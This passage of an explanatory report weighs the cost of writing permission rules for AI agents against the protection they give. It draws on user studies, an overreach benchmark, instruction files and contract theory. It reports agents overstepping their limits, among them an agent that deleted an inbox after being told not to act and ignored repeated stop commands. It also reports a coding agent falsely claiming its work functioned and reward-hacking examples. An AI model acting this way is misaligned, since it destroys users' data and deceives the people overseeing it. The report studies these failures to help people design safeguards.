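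They don't seem to have rushed, since they took about 9 seconds per prompt, while the people who approved everything took about 8. They also saw fewer prompts, so approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the risky part was over, or they assumed that a prompt meant the action was consistent with their rules. Yan did not ask participants why, and the three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot identify the cause.

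### Holding a preference and committing to a rule

Before the simulated day, all participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, two for each category. In each of the first three categories, one question described a requested or clearly useful action, and the other described something the assistant had decided to do unasked. The 35 rule writers gave 140 pairs of answers to compare with their rules.

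The two answers differed in 66 pairs, and 53 of these led to an "ask" rule. That is reasonable, because a single rule about spending cannot express that a person wants the assistant to pay a necessary fee but not buy an optional extra. In another 52 pairs both answers were "ask", and nearly all of those became "ask" rules too.

In the other 22 pairs, the person gave the same firm answer twice, either "do it automatically" or "never". People chose the matching rule for only 11 of these pairs and chose "ask" for 10. In those 10 cases, they had a clear preference about both examples but did not want to commit to it for every future case. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment.

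The four categories would have made commitment risky in most cases:

| Category | Necessary actions | Overreach actions | People who chose "ask", out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| Sending or publishing | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Deleting | 2 | 1 | 29 |
| Private information | 0 | 2 | 23 |

Choosing "never" for all four categories would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but it would also have falsely blocked six of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Choosing "allow" for all four would have let everything through. In the first three categories, no firm rule could separate the necessary actions from the others.

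In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing else. Of the 35 people in the group, ten chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". If everyone had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, about as much as the group with automated review, instead of 40%.

However, a firm rule looks obviously right only to someone who has seen the script, and the participants did not know what the assistant would do that day. A person who chose "ask" may have wanted to keep other uses possible, such as getting help with a budget next month, which would require reading bank transactions.

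People who ask to decide case by case may not apply their earlier preferences. In the rule-writing group, Yan found 56 prompts that asked a person to approve overreach after that person had answered "never" to a matching question. People approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. Their rules allowed this because "ask" left the decision open.

The wording may explain some of these reversals. The earlier questions included a reminder that the participant had not requested the action, such as reading private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". The prompt gave only the action, "Read your private messages", so participants had to remember the original task to recognize the overreach. But all three groups saw the same wording, so it cannot explain why the rule writers approved more.

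People who know the technology well can be just as reluctant to commit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time. Others had firm limits, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Yan's results are a reason to check such statements against what people do when a prompt appears.

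### When the rules would pay for themselves

Yan did not calculate a break-even count, but the averages in the paper allow a rough estimate. Together, the rule writers spent 3,414.6 seconds answering prompts, or about 98 seconds per person. Their total time averaged 128.8 seconds, which leaves about 31 seconds for writing the four rules.

The group that approved everything spent 7.9 seconds per action. The rule writers spent 5.4 seconds per action, excluding set-up but including actions that ran or stopped without a prompt. The rules saved about 2.5 seconds per action, which made up for the 31 seconds of set-up after about 13 actions.

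This estimate is very uncertain because the time difference between the groups was not reliable. If the set-up takes 31 seconds, the break-even count ranges from about 7 to 53 actions across Yan's confidence interval. Even 53 actions might take an active agent only a few days, so writing the rules is a small burden.

The weaker protection matters more. Once the user has recovered the set-up time, the rules save about 45 seconds per day of 18 actions but let through 1.4 more cases of overreach. If each case loses the user more than about half a minute on average, the rules never save time overall. A person who values an hour at $30 loses the equivalent of 24 minutes if the agent buys $12 insurance they don't want, but nothing if they are happy to have it. Whether the rules save time therefore depends on how many of the extra actions the user would regret.

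In this experiment, users of the automated reviewer spent less time than the rule writers and blocked more overreach, without writing any rules. The four rules would become faster after about 25 actions. But the reviewer sent every case of overreach to the user, and a reviewer that let some through would have offered less protection.

### Limits of the experiment

Nobody lost money or had their messages read, so participants might have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts. But this applies to all three groups and would not by itself explain the difference between them.

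Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone because it was smaller. The later participants might have differed from the earlier ones, so Yan repeated the analysis without them. The gap was somewhat larger among the remaining 94 people, at 25 points compared with approving everything and 19 points compared with automated review, so the late additions did not create the result. Only 16 of those 94 people wrote rules.

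The participants had only four broad categories, and they might have chosen "ask" less often with narrower ones. The private-information category suggests that breadth was not the only reason they chose "ask", but it contained just two actions.

The experiment also lasted a single short session and involved no upkeep. Nobody connected a new service, changed their mind about a rule or had to remember what they had chosen a month earlier. At a saving of 2.5 seconds per action, one minute of upkeep cancels out the time saved on 24 actions. But people might learn from experience and replace an "ask" with a firm rule after answering the same prompt several times.

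Finally, Yan had assigned every action to its category by hand. A real agent needs software to do this, because a tool's technical name may not show that it spends money or deletes files. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and uses a Claude model to classify each tool from its name, description and list of inputs. Three people also labeled 120 tools. The model's main type of action matched their labels 90% of the time on the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions.

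Those errors would weaken even a firm rule. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and stopped 4% of the others. When it sent uncertain cases to the user, the share of blocked tools it missed fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Yan concluded that the program was not reliable enough to be the only barrier. It also classifies tools by what they can do in general, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a tool from a harmful one.

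### Making rules easier to commit to

Yan's first suggestion is to show users what choosing "ask" will lead to. Before they choose it, the settings page could list typical actions that would trigger a prompt and estimate how often prompts would appear. Someone who chose "ask" for all four categories in the experiment would have learned that they would still have to decide on 13 of the day's 18 actions.

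Narrower rules might also help, such as one for messages to a particular person or purchases below a certain amount. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Options, Not Clicks* with 16 people who had used AI agents. Their program, ConLeash, offers to make an approval permanent within limits, such as sending files from one folder to one recipient. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three others with ordinary prompts, where "Always Allow" covers everything a tool can do.

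With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Earlier approvals also covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so those actions needed no prompt. People who rarely commit to a broad rule may be willing to commit to a narrow one. However, the sample was small, and its participants were more familiar with agents than Yan's were. ConLeash also prompts the user again whenever an action goes beyond the limits. This protects users only if they refuse unwanted actions, and Yan's participants often did not refuse them.

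Li and colleagues also let participants write absolute prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 rules. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to convert. That rule could mean only that the agent should not delete or edit the photos, or that it should not open them at all.

Yan also proposes that the agent suggest a narrow rule after the user has made the same decision several times. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the agent could offer to stop asking about that colleague while still asking about new recipients. This would spread the work of writing rules over many small decisions, as ripple-down rules did for pathologists. It is also a step toward predicting what a user would permit.

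But past approvals may be as poor a guide here as in companies' access reviews. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired or short of time. In Yan's experiment, 15 of the 23 people who received a prompt about bank transactions approved it. An agent that learned from this would have proposed "allow" to all 23, including the eight who didn't approve it.

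A single decision may also be a poor basis for a broader rule. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* describes Janus as a framework for comparing permission assistants. One of the assistants in Janus generalizes from a single answer. Yan notes that tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Yan would therefore require the user to confirm every suggested rule and would allow one-time exceptions, so that users don't have to rewrite a rule for an unusual request.

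Yan proposes a short countdown instead of a prompt for actions that the user can reverse. The agent would go ahead unless the user canceled in time. This would suit a change to a calendar event or an email moved to the trash. It would help less with the overreach in the experiment, because a user can't undo an agent's reading of private messages and couldn't stop it if they were away from the screen during the countdown.

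## Written instructions: a deleted inbox and growing rule files

A written instruction such as "don't send anything until I've seen it" takes seconds to type and can be as narrow or broad as the user likes, unlike the four fixed categories in Yan's experiment. But it works only if the agent keeps it in context and interprets it correctly on every run.

### How an instruction differs from an enforced rule

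A language model chooses each action based on everything in one long text, called its context. For an email agent, this contains the provider's general instructions, the user's request, the messages the agent has opened and the results of its earlier actions. The user's rule may be one sentence among tens of thousands of words, and only the model's training makes it give that sentence more weight than the rest.

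An enforced rule operates outside the model. If the model proposes deleting an email, ordinary software checks the proposal against the rule and either deletes the email or refuses. This works even if the model has lost track of the rule, but enforced rules usually take longer to write.

A model may misread an instruction, for example by taking "clean up my inbox" as permission to delete messages the user only wanted to archive. It may also give more weight to something else in the context, such as an older instruction to be proactive. An instruction can also be lost when the context, which holds a limited amount of text, is nearly full. Many agents then have a model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary, a process developers call compaction. If the summary leaves out the user's rule, the agent continues without it.

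### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

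The agent started deleting messages. Yue's posts and screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduced, show one of its commands with a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except a list of messages to keep. Yue asked from her phone what was going on, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It continued until she ran to the Mac mini and shut it down.

Yue said the real inbox was much larger than the test one, so the agent had to compact its context and lost her instruction in the process. The weeks of trials could not have revealed this, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She was not certain this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have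 missed one.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. It is also unclear how long Yue spent on recovery.

Yue's seven-word rule took a few seconds to type, so W in the break-even formula was close to zero. The loss came later, through h. She could have let the agent read mail but not delete it, which might have taken a few minutes to set up. She would then have had to delete the suggested messages herself or grant a further permission after reading the list. That is little work for a single cleanup, but it would have seemed pointless after weeks in which the written rule had been enough.

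Afterwards the agent apologized and said it had saved a hard rule in its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. This was another written instruction. A saved file is safer than a sentence in a conversation because the agent can reload it after compaction, but the model still has to follow it.

### How often compaction loses a rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using a simulated inbox and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions.

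In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in two of those, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the rule was lost. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In those 13, the agent had the repeated rule but also a summary that could describe the task as deleting mail.

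If restoring an inbox takes an hour and there is a 30% chance of having to do it, the user loses an average of 18 minutes per session. Repeating the rule after compaction takes five seconds and reduces the average loss to about 8 minutes. But the user has to know that compaction has just happened, and someone who has left the agent to work alone won't be there to repeat the rule.

Wang and colleagues also inserted rules into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks, and the summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. Wording helped a little. With one summarizer, calling a rule an important constraint raised the share that survived in tool-using sessions from 24% to 38%. Session length mattered more, since about 90% of rules could survive in sessions of 10,000 tokens. A user can therefore partly protect an instruction by giving the agent small jobs and starting a new session for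 each.

Stronger models also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and two in three after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Yet for the models with the largest contexts, forcing compaction earlier or later barely changed task scores, so checking only whether an agent finishes the job would not reveal the missing rules.

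This failure has a remedy that takes fairly little computing time. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages, copy any rules into a separate list and attach that list to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra model took at most 13 seconds for a context of 100,000 tokens. If a provider built this in, users would not have to write anything more.

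### Overreach in a fifth of test runs

Agents also exceed their instructions when the instructions are still in view. Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026). They started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, and turned them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance, healthcare and office work.

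The user stated the agent's authority only through an ordinary request, so the agent had to infer the limits. In one task, the user asked the agent to find out why a program would not compile and to consult a forum, and the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The software did not block such actions, and the researchers made sure no text warned against the particular action they were looking for. The agent could complete each task without crossing the limits, and it could contact a simulated user at any time.

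Each task also included pressure to overstep. A request might be vague, an old instruction might still seem to apply, or the permitted route might take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 tasks, the pressure came from malicious text, such as a forged approval.

The researchers ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They used two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% contained overreach. The average rate ranged from 15.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.7% for GLM 5.3. Both of these models completed about 95% of the tasks, so an agent's ability to finish a task did not indicate whether it would stay within its authority.

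| Runs compared | Share with overreach |
|---|---|
| Agent asked the user something before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not ask before finishing | 21.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure (matched tasks) | 23.5% |
| Malicious text (matched tasks) | 17.6% |
| Overreach would cause direct harm (matched tasks) | 17.9% |
| Overreach would cause no direct harm (matched tasks) | 20.8% |

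Agents overreached less often in runs where they asked the user a question, and this held for every model and harness. This does not prove that asking prevents overreach, because an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways, or may be working on a task where the limit is easier to see. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs that included a question, the agent asked its first question only after it had overreached. Asking might also help real users less, because the simulated user refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, while Yan's participants approved many of them.

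More reasoning made no difference overall. The difference between harmful and harmless overreach could be due to chance, but agents clearly resisted malicious text better than ordinary pressure. This may be because developers have worked hard on defenses against attacks. In everyday use, a user is more likely to have a problem with an agent that tidies a folder it wasn't asked to touch than with an attack.

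Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one, which is too pessimistic for everyday use because the tasks came from known failures and all contained some pressure. But the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance for each task, and they meant each run to last no more than five minutes, while a longer session gives an agent more opportunities to overstep.

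The failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The researchers ran 30 tasks three times with each combination of model, effort and harness, and 24.3% of these sets of three runs contained at least one overreach. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, about 47% of the sets would contain one. A user who tries out a recurring task a few times and checks the results should therefore find many of its problems, as long as the trial resembles the real work more closely than Yue's test inbox did.

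In the receipts example, h was 1 minute per run. An overreach rate of 19.2% would give the same h if the user lost about five minutes in each case. They might lose less time if the agent deleted a few promotional emails, and could lose far more if it posted confidential code.

### Instruction files and their upkeep

People who use an agent regularly save their instructions so they don't have to repeat them in every session. Programmers have done this most, with files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that coding agents load automatically at the start of a session. Such a file might explain how to run a project's tests, which style to follow and which folders to leave alone. Many of these files are public, along with their full change history, so researchers can measure the upkeep.

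*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 files from 1,925 projects. In the table, a commit is a saved set of changes, and the first commit is the one that created the file.

| | Claude Code | OpenAI Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 922 | 694 | 687 |
| Median length in words | 485 | 336 | 535 |
| Files with more than one commit | 67.0% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
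| Average commits per file | 6.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Median time between commits | 24 hours | 22 hours | 68 hours |

Developers mostly added to these files. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three agents. In a sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions and 32 corrected existing ones, but fewer than 20 removed any. GARVAN-ES1's rule base grew in much the same way.

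*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025) found less activity. Half of its 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed, and 23% had changed once. The two results are closer than they look, because about 41% of the Codex files in Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' study, which are also named AGENTS.md, had only one commit. The format was introduced in August 2025 and this study dates from October, so many of its files were probably only weeks old. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also chose projects in which coding agents were already contributing, so developers had more reason to revise their instructions.

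If each later edit takes ten minutes, the average Claude Code file has taken about 50 minutes to maintain so far. A team that uses an agent every day would hardly notice this. But upkeep varies widely, and a third of the files had not been edited since they were created, either because they worked or because nobody was maintaining them.

These files mainly contain directions for doing the work. In a sample of 332, about 76% covered testing and only 14.8% covered security. Their length and edit rate therefore indicate how much effort people put into written instructions in general, but are a much weaker measure of the effort put into limiting what an agent may do.

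### Do the files help?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. For 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects, the files came from the projects' developers and averaged 641 words. For another 300 tasks, from popular projects that had no such file, the agents generated their own.

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Having a model write the rules saves the user's time, but in this test the generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, and raised running costs by 20% and 23% respectively.

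The agents did follow the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher costs. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that an agent could not learn from the project itself.

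An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues seems to contradict the finding on cost. It found that agents with an AGENTS.md file ran for 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens, as Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues report in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026). Khatri notes in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) that this study used Codex agents and counted the tokens they wrote. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the total cost, including the text that agents read, for agents from three companies.

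Khatri tested whether instruction files help coding agents, using 17 tasks from three Python projects whose files had 248, 477 and 1,236 words. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without a file and 56.9% with one. Most of the near misses that Khatri examined came from errors of design or precision, which no instruction in the file would have prevented. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since it would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time.

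One sentence did seem to save time. It was a warning in the file for a project called opshin that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This came from only five tasks, and Codex did not speed up, but the result fits the advice to write down only what the agent could not easily find out.

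The extra running cost matters little to someone whose own time is the main expense. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a developer's file raised the cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, the extra 15 cents equals 18 seconds of work. Success in the experiments was also measured by whether the finished code passed its tests, so a rule that stopped an agent from deleting a database would not have counted toward it.

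### What happens as instructions multiply

Voria and colleagues checked whether agents in real projects obeyed their instruction files. They collected 621 versions of these files and 6,541 commits that agents made under them, then wrote small programs to test whether each commit complied with each instruction. Agents complied more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they never followed. This split varied with the type of instruction and the agent.

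This split makes a rule file easier to maintain, because the user can find the rules that never work and reword them, enforce them with software, or delete them. If agents broke every rule now and then at random, the user would have to watch all of them.

There is less evidence on how compliance changes with the number of rules. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a finding by Dente, Satriani and Papotti that coding agents break more structural requirements as they accumulate. It also cites work by Gamage showing that instructions to leave something out weaken as a conversation gets longer.

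As a list of rules grows, an agent becomes more likely to break at least one, even if it follows each rule as reliably in a long list as it would alone. If an agent follows each rule 99% of the time and the failures are independent, it follows all the rules in 90% of runs when there are 10, but in only 61% when there are 50. Each new rule may still prevent more harm than it causes, but adding rules is unlikely to produce an agent that breaks none of them.

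### Fifty-two guardrails in two weeks

Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that for most business processes, the work of making agents reliable often outweighs the benefit. Christopher Meiklejohn, a programmer building a social app for live music called Zabriskie, has described doing that work himself. He started with rules in a CLAUDE.md file. For months he watched agents read a rule, acknowledge it and then break it, so he began enforcing rules with hooks, small programs that run before an action and can block it.

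In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) counted 52 new guardrails in the two weeks before May 3, more than in the previous two months. He wrote each one after the agent had caused a specific problem. One hook stops the agent from uploading code unless it has run the tests since its last change. Another looks for fixed color codes, which break the app's dark mode. A third checks changes to the database, because one change had erased users' attendance records for bands that played twice in a day. He had to write one guardrail, which stops the agent from editing finished branches of the code, four times.

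The failures he logged still rose from 22 in the first week to 34 in the second, and serious ones rose from 9 to 11. In about half of the failures each week, the agent had claimed that something worked when it did not. Each hook stopped the mistake it was written for, but the agent then made a different one. If each guardrail took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, 52 would take 13 hours, and he was still checking every feature by hand. He concluded that a redesign that had needed five rounds of changes would have been less work to do himself.

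The log does not show that the guardrails were useless. Meiklejohn may have given the agent more work in the second week or recorded problems more diligently, and he changed models during the period. Without the hooks there might have been 50 failures. But the guardrails clearly did not reduce the checking he had to do, which is r in the break-even formula. Checking is hard to reduce with rules, because a rule can require a screenshot or a test but cannot easily require that a page look right to a person.

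### A test for each rule

Around the start of those two weeks, Meiklejohn removed his most elaborate guardrail. *The Tax on the Happy Path* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes it as a gate that every change to the app had to pass. The agent had to file a permit listing the parts of the code it would change, the level of risk and the tests it would run. For riskier changes, it also had to supply proof that the tests had passed. Whenever someone updated the main version of the app, that proof became invalid, and in a busy week the agent could have to rerun the tests five or six times for one change.

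Meiklejohn looked at the last 100 automated checks, about a week's work. The gate had blocked four changes, all of which also failed the ordinary tests. It had caught no changes outside the permitted area. He now asks whether any such guardrail catches failures that other checks would miss, and whether complying with it over the life of the project is less of a burden than the failures it prevents.

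The second question is the break-even comparison applied to a single rule. The gate added overhead to every change, so doing more work could never make it worthwhile. Most of that overhead was computing time and waiting, though Meiklejohn had also repaired the gate after it failed in nine different ways.

His evidence on the first question is weaker. The agents may have stayed within their permitted areas because the gate was there, in which case removing it would bring the violations back. A week is also too short to judge protection against rare failures. Even if 100 checks find no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If each failure took ten hours to repair, a gate that prevented them could save an average of up to 18 minutes per check. Judged the same way, a technical barrier against deleting mail would have looked like a waste of effort throughout Yue's weeks with the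 test inbox.

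## How people delegate without writing everything down

An office assistant's contract sets the pay, hours and notice period, and describes the duties in a few lines that often end with something like "other tasks as required". It has no clause against giving the employer's home address to a stranger or throwing away unopened mail, and the employer does not write 52 rules in the first two weeks. Most assistants do the job well anyway, so employers can delegate a lot of work with few written instructions. Economists and legal scholars have long studied why this works, and some have applied their explanations to AI.

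### Orders within a range

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared employment with an ordinary sale. A buyer and seller agree on exactly what the seller will deliver and at what price, while a worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's orders within a certain range. *What Is the Difference between an Employment Contract and a Sales Contract?* (2020), a Japanese review of Simon's paper, notes that the worker and employer exchange nothing when they sign. The worker does the work later, under orders, and much of the agreement remains implicit.

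This arrangement is useful when the employer does not know in advance which work they will need. Suppose an office needs either filing or phone work each day, with equal probability, and finds out only that morning. The needed task is worth $200 and the other $120. If the employer buys a month of filing in advance, each day is worth $160 on average. If the employer instead buys the right to choose the task each morning, each day is worth $200, so they can offer up to $40 a day extra for that right.

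A worker who doesn't much mind which task comes up might accept $15 extra, and both sides would gain. But if the employer also wanted the right to have the worker repair the roof, the worker might demand $60, and the two would then leave roof repairs out of the contract. Simon's model thus explains both why workers accept authority and why they limit it.

Like an employer, a user gives an agent orders as needs arise. But the limits in an employment contract mainly protect the worker from unwelcome orders, while guardrails protect the user and other people from the way the agent carries out an order.

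### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

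People leave gaps in contracts for several reasons. They may not think of a situation, or may decide it is too unlikely to be worth a clause. A court may be unable to verify some things, such as how hard someone tried. The two sides may also expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. Sometimes one side keeps quiet on purpose, as when an athlete with a hidden injury avoids asking for an injury clause because asking would reveal it.

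Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, also accounts for the effort of imagining what could go wrong. That effort may not lead to a new clause, so people rely on rules of thumb and stop early.

### Too few duties or too few exceptions

If each clause of a contract costs something to write, some gaps are worth leaving. Battigalli and Maggi (2002) modeled this in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* by assigning a cost to describing circumstances and actions. The best contract may then be incomplete in two ways. It leaves discretion if it doesn't specify in enough detail what to do, and it is rigid if it specifies an action but omits exceptions.

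Suppose a homeowner hires someone to look after the garden. The gardener should water it on nine days out of ten, but not on the tenth, when it has rained. Without instructions, the gardener makes the wrong choice on three days out of ten. Each mistake is as bad for the owner as losing 5 minutes, and each clause of instructions takes the owner 10 minutes to write. The owner can write nothing, write "water the garden every day", or add a second clause, "unless it has rained".

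| Minutes lost, including writing | 5 days | 15 days | 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause (discretion) | 7.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| "Water every day" (rigidity) | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30 |
| "Water every day unless it has rained" | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For a job of less than 10 days, the owner should write nothing. For a job of 10 to 20 days, the owner should write the rigid instruction, even though it will sometimes be wrong. For a longer job, the exception is worth writing too. The stakes matter as much as the number of days. If each mistake were ten times as expensive, the owner should write the exception for any job longer than two days.

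The result also depends on the gardener's judgment. A gardener who makes the wrong choice only one day in 20 does better with no instructions than with a rule to water every day, however long the job lasts, because the rule would force watering on rainy days. Writing in the exception for rain would be worthwhile only if the job lasted more than 80 days. A learned norm could similarly save the user from writing rules, if the agent guessed well enough.

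The owner could also phone every morning with instructions for that day. If each call took 2 minutes, 40 days of calls would take 80 minutes, compared with 20 for the full written contract. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) examines the choice between repeated short agreements and one that covers contingencies in advance. Depending on the effort each takes, the best plan may be a default instruction that the two sides amend when exceptions come up, much as pathologists added exceptions to ripple-down rules.

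### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a related choice between setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and forbidding driving at an unreasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) calls the speed limit a rule, because lawmakers decide what is too fast before anyone drives, and the ban on unreasonable speed a standard, because a court decides afterwards.

A rule is usually more expensive to write, since someone has to work out the right limit in advance. A standard is more expensive to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would accept and the court has to judge each case. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often. A rule pays when

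number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

This resembles the break-even formula, but it compares two ways of limiting the same work.

Suppose a user wants an agent to book hotels. The standard "book somewhere reasonable" takes a few seconds to write. A rule with a maximum price for each city, a maximum distance from the meeting and acceptable cancellation terms takes 40 minutes. The user can check a booking against the rule in 1 minute, but needs 5 minutes to decide whether a hotel is reasonable. The rule saves 4 minutes per booking, so it takes ten bookings to make up for the time spent writing it.

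Someone who travels once a month saves 8 minutes in the first year. If hotel prices rise and the traveler spends 10 minutes revising the limits, they lose 2 minutes instead. A company with 50 such travelers makes 600 bookings a year, so the same rule saves it 2,360 minutes, or about 39 hours. One person with an agent has much less reason to write rules than a company or a legislature does.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice of how much detail to include. The common complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones may come from comparing a simple rule with a complicated standard. A table of price limits by city and season would fit much better than a single limit for every city, but it would take longer to write.

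A language model can apply a standard without using much of the user's time. For example, the automated check in Claude Code judges an agent's actions against criteria written in ordinary language. If an agent judged "reasonable" as well as the user would, the user could check either kind of booking in a minute, and the rule would never save back the 40 minutes spent on it. But if the agent misjudged one booking in 30, and each mistake took two hours to fix, the user would lose an average of 4 minutes per booking under the standard. A rule that prevented those mistakes would again save time overall after the tenth booking.

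### Terms that nobody writes

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete contracts too. Developers often train a system with a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, but they cannot anticipate every outcome. For example, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful engineers.

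In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because breaking it does not lower the reward. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, even if their contract covered only boxes.

Law and custom add implied terms to the written contract between a worker and an employer, such as a duty not to break the employer's belongings. A worker who breaks a vase may lose the job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. The employer can leave vases out of the contract because both sides know roughly how a court or their neighbors would fill the gap. The same customs protect the worker, who doesn't have to finish the job if the employer locks the door.

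An instruction to disturb nothing would not replace this knowledge. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people and there is no other way through, the worker should probably break the vase. If the vase is sacred to those people, the right choice may change again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want a machine to be able to predict what a community would condemn in a particular situation, instead of being given a fixed list of norms. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences.

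They also warn that rewarding what is easy to measure can harm the rest of the work. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative teaching, so a fixed salary can work better. Meiklejohn had a similar problem with his coding agent because tests were easier to require than a page that looked right.

### What an agent lacks

The comparison with employees works only if agents have something that serves the same purpose as these customs and penalties. A human assistant who gives a stranger the employer's address may lose the job and the chance of a good reference. An agent has no career to protect and, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?*, gets no benefit from being paid. The user can cancel the service, but this penalizes the company that provides it. The company may then improve the next version, which is a slow way to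 correct one agent's behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognized that outside penalties would be hard to transfer to machines. They suggested an artificial counterpart to guilt, in which the system assigns a loss to any action it predicts people would condemn. Training on human feedback does something similar by discouraging responses that people rate badly, but most of that training happens before the agent starts working with its user.

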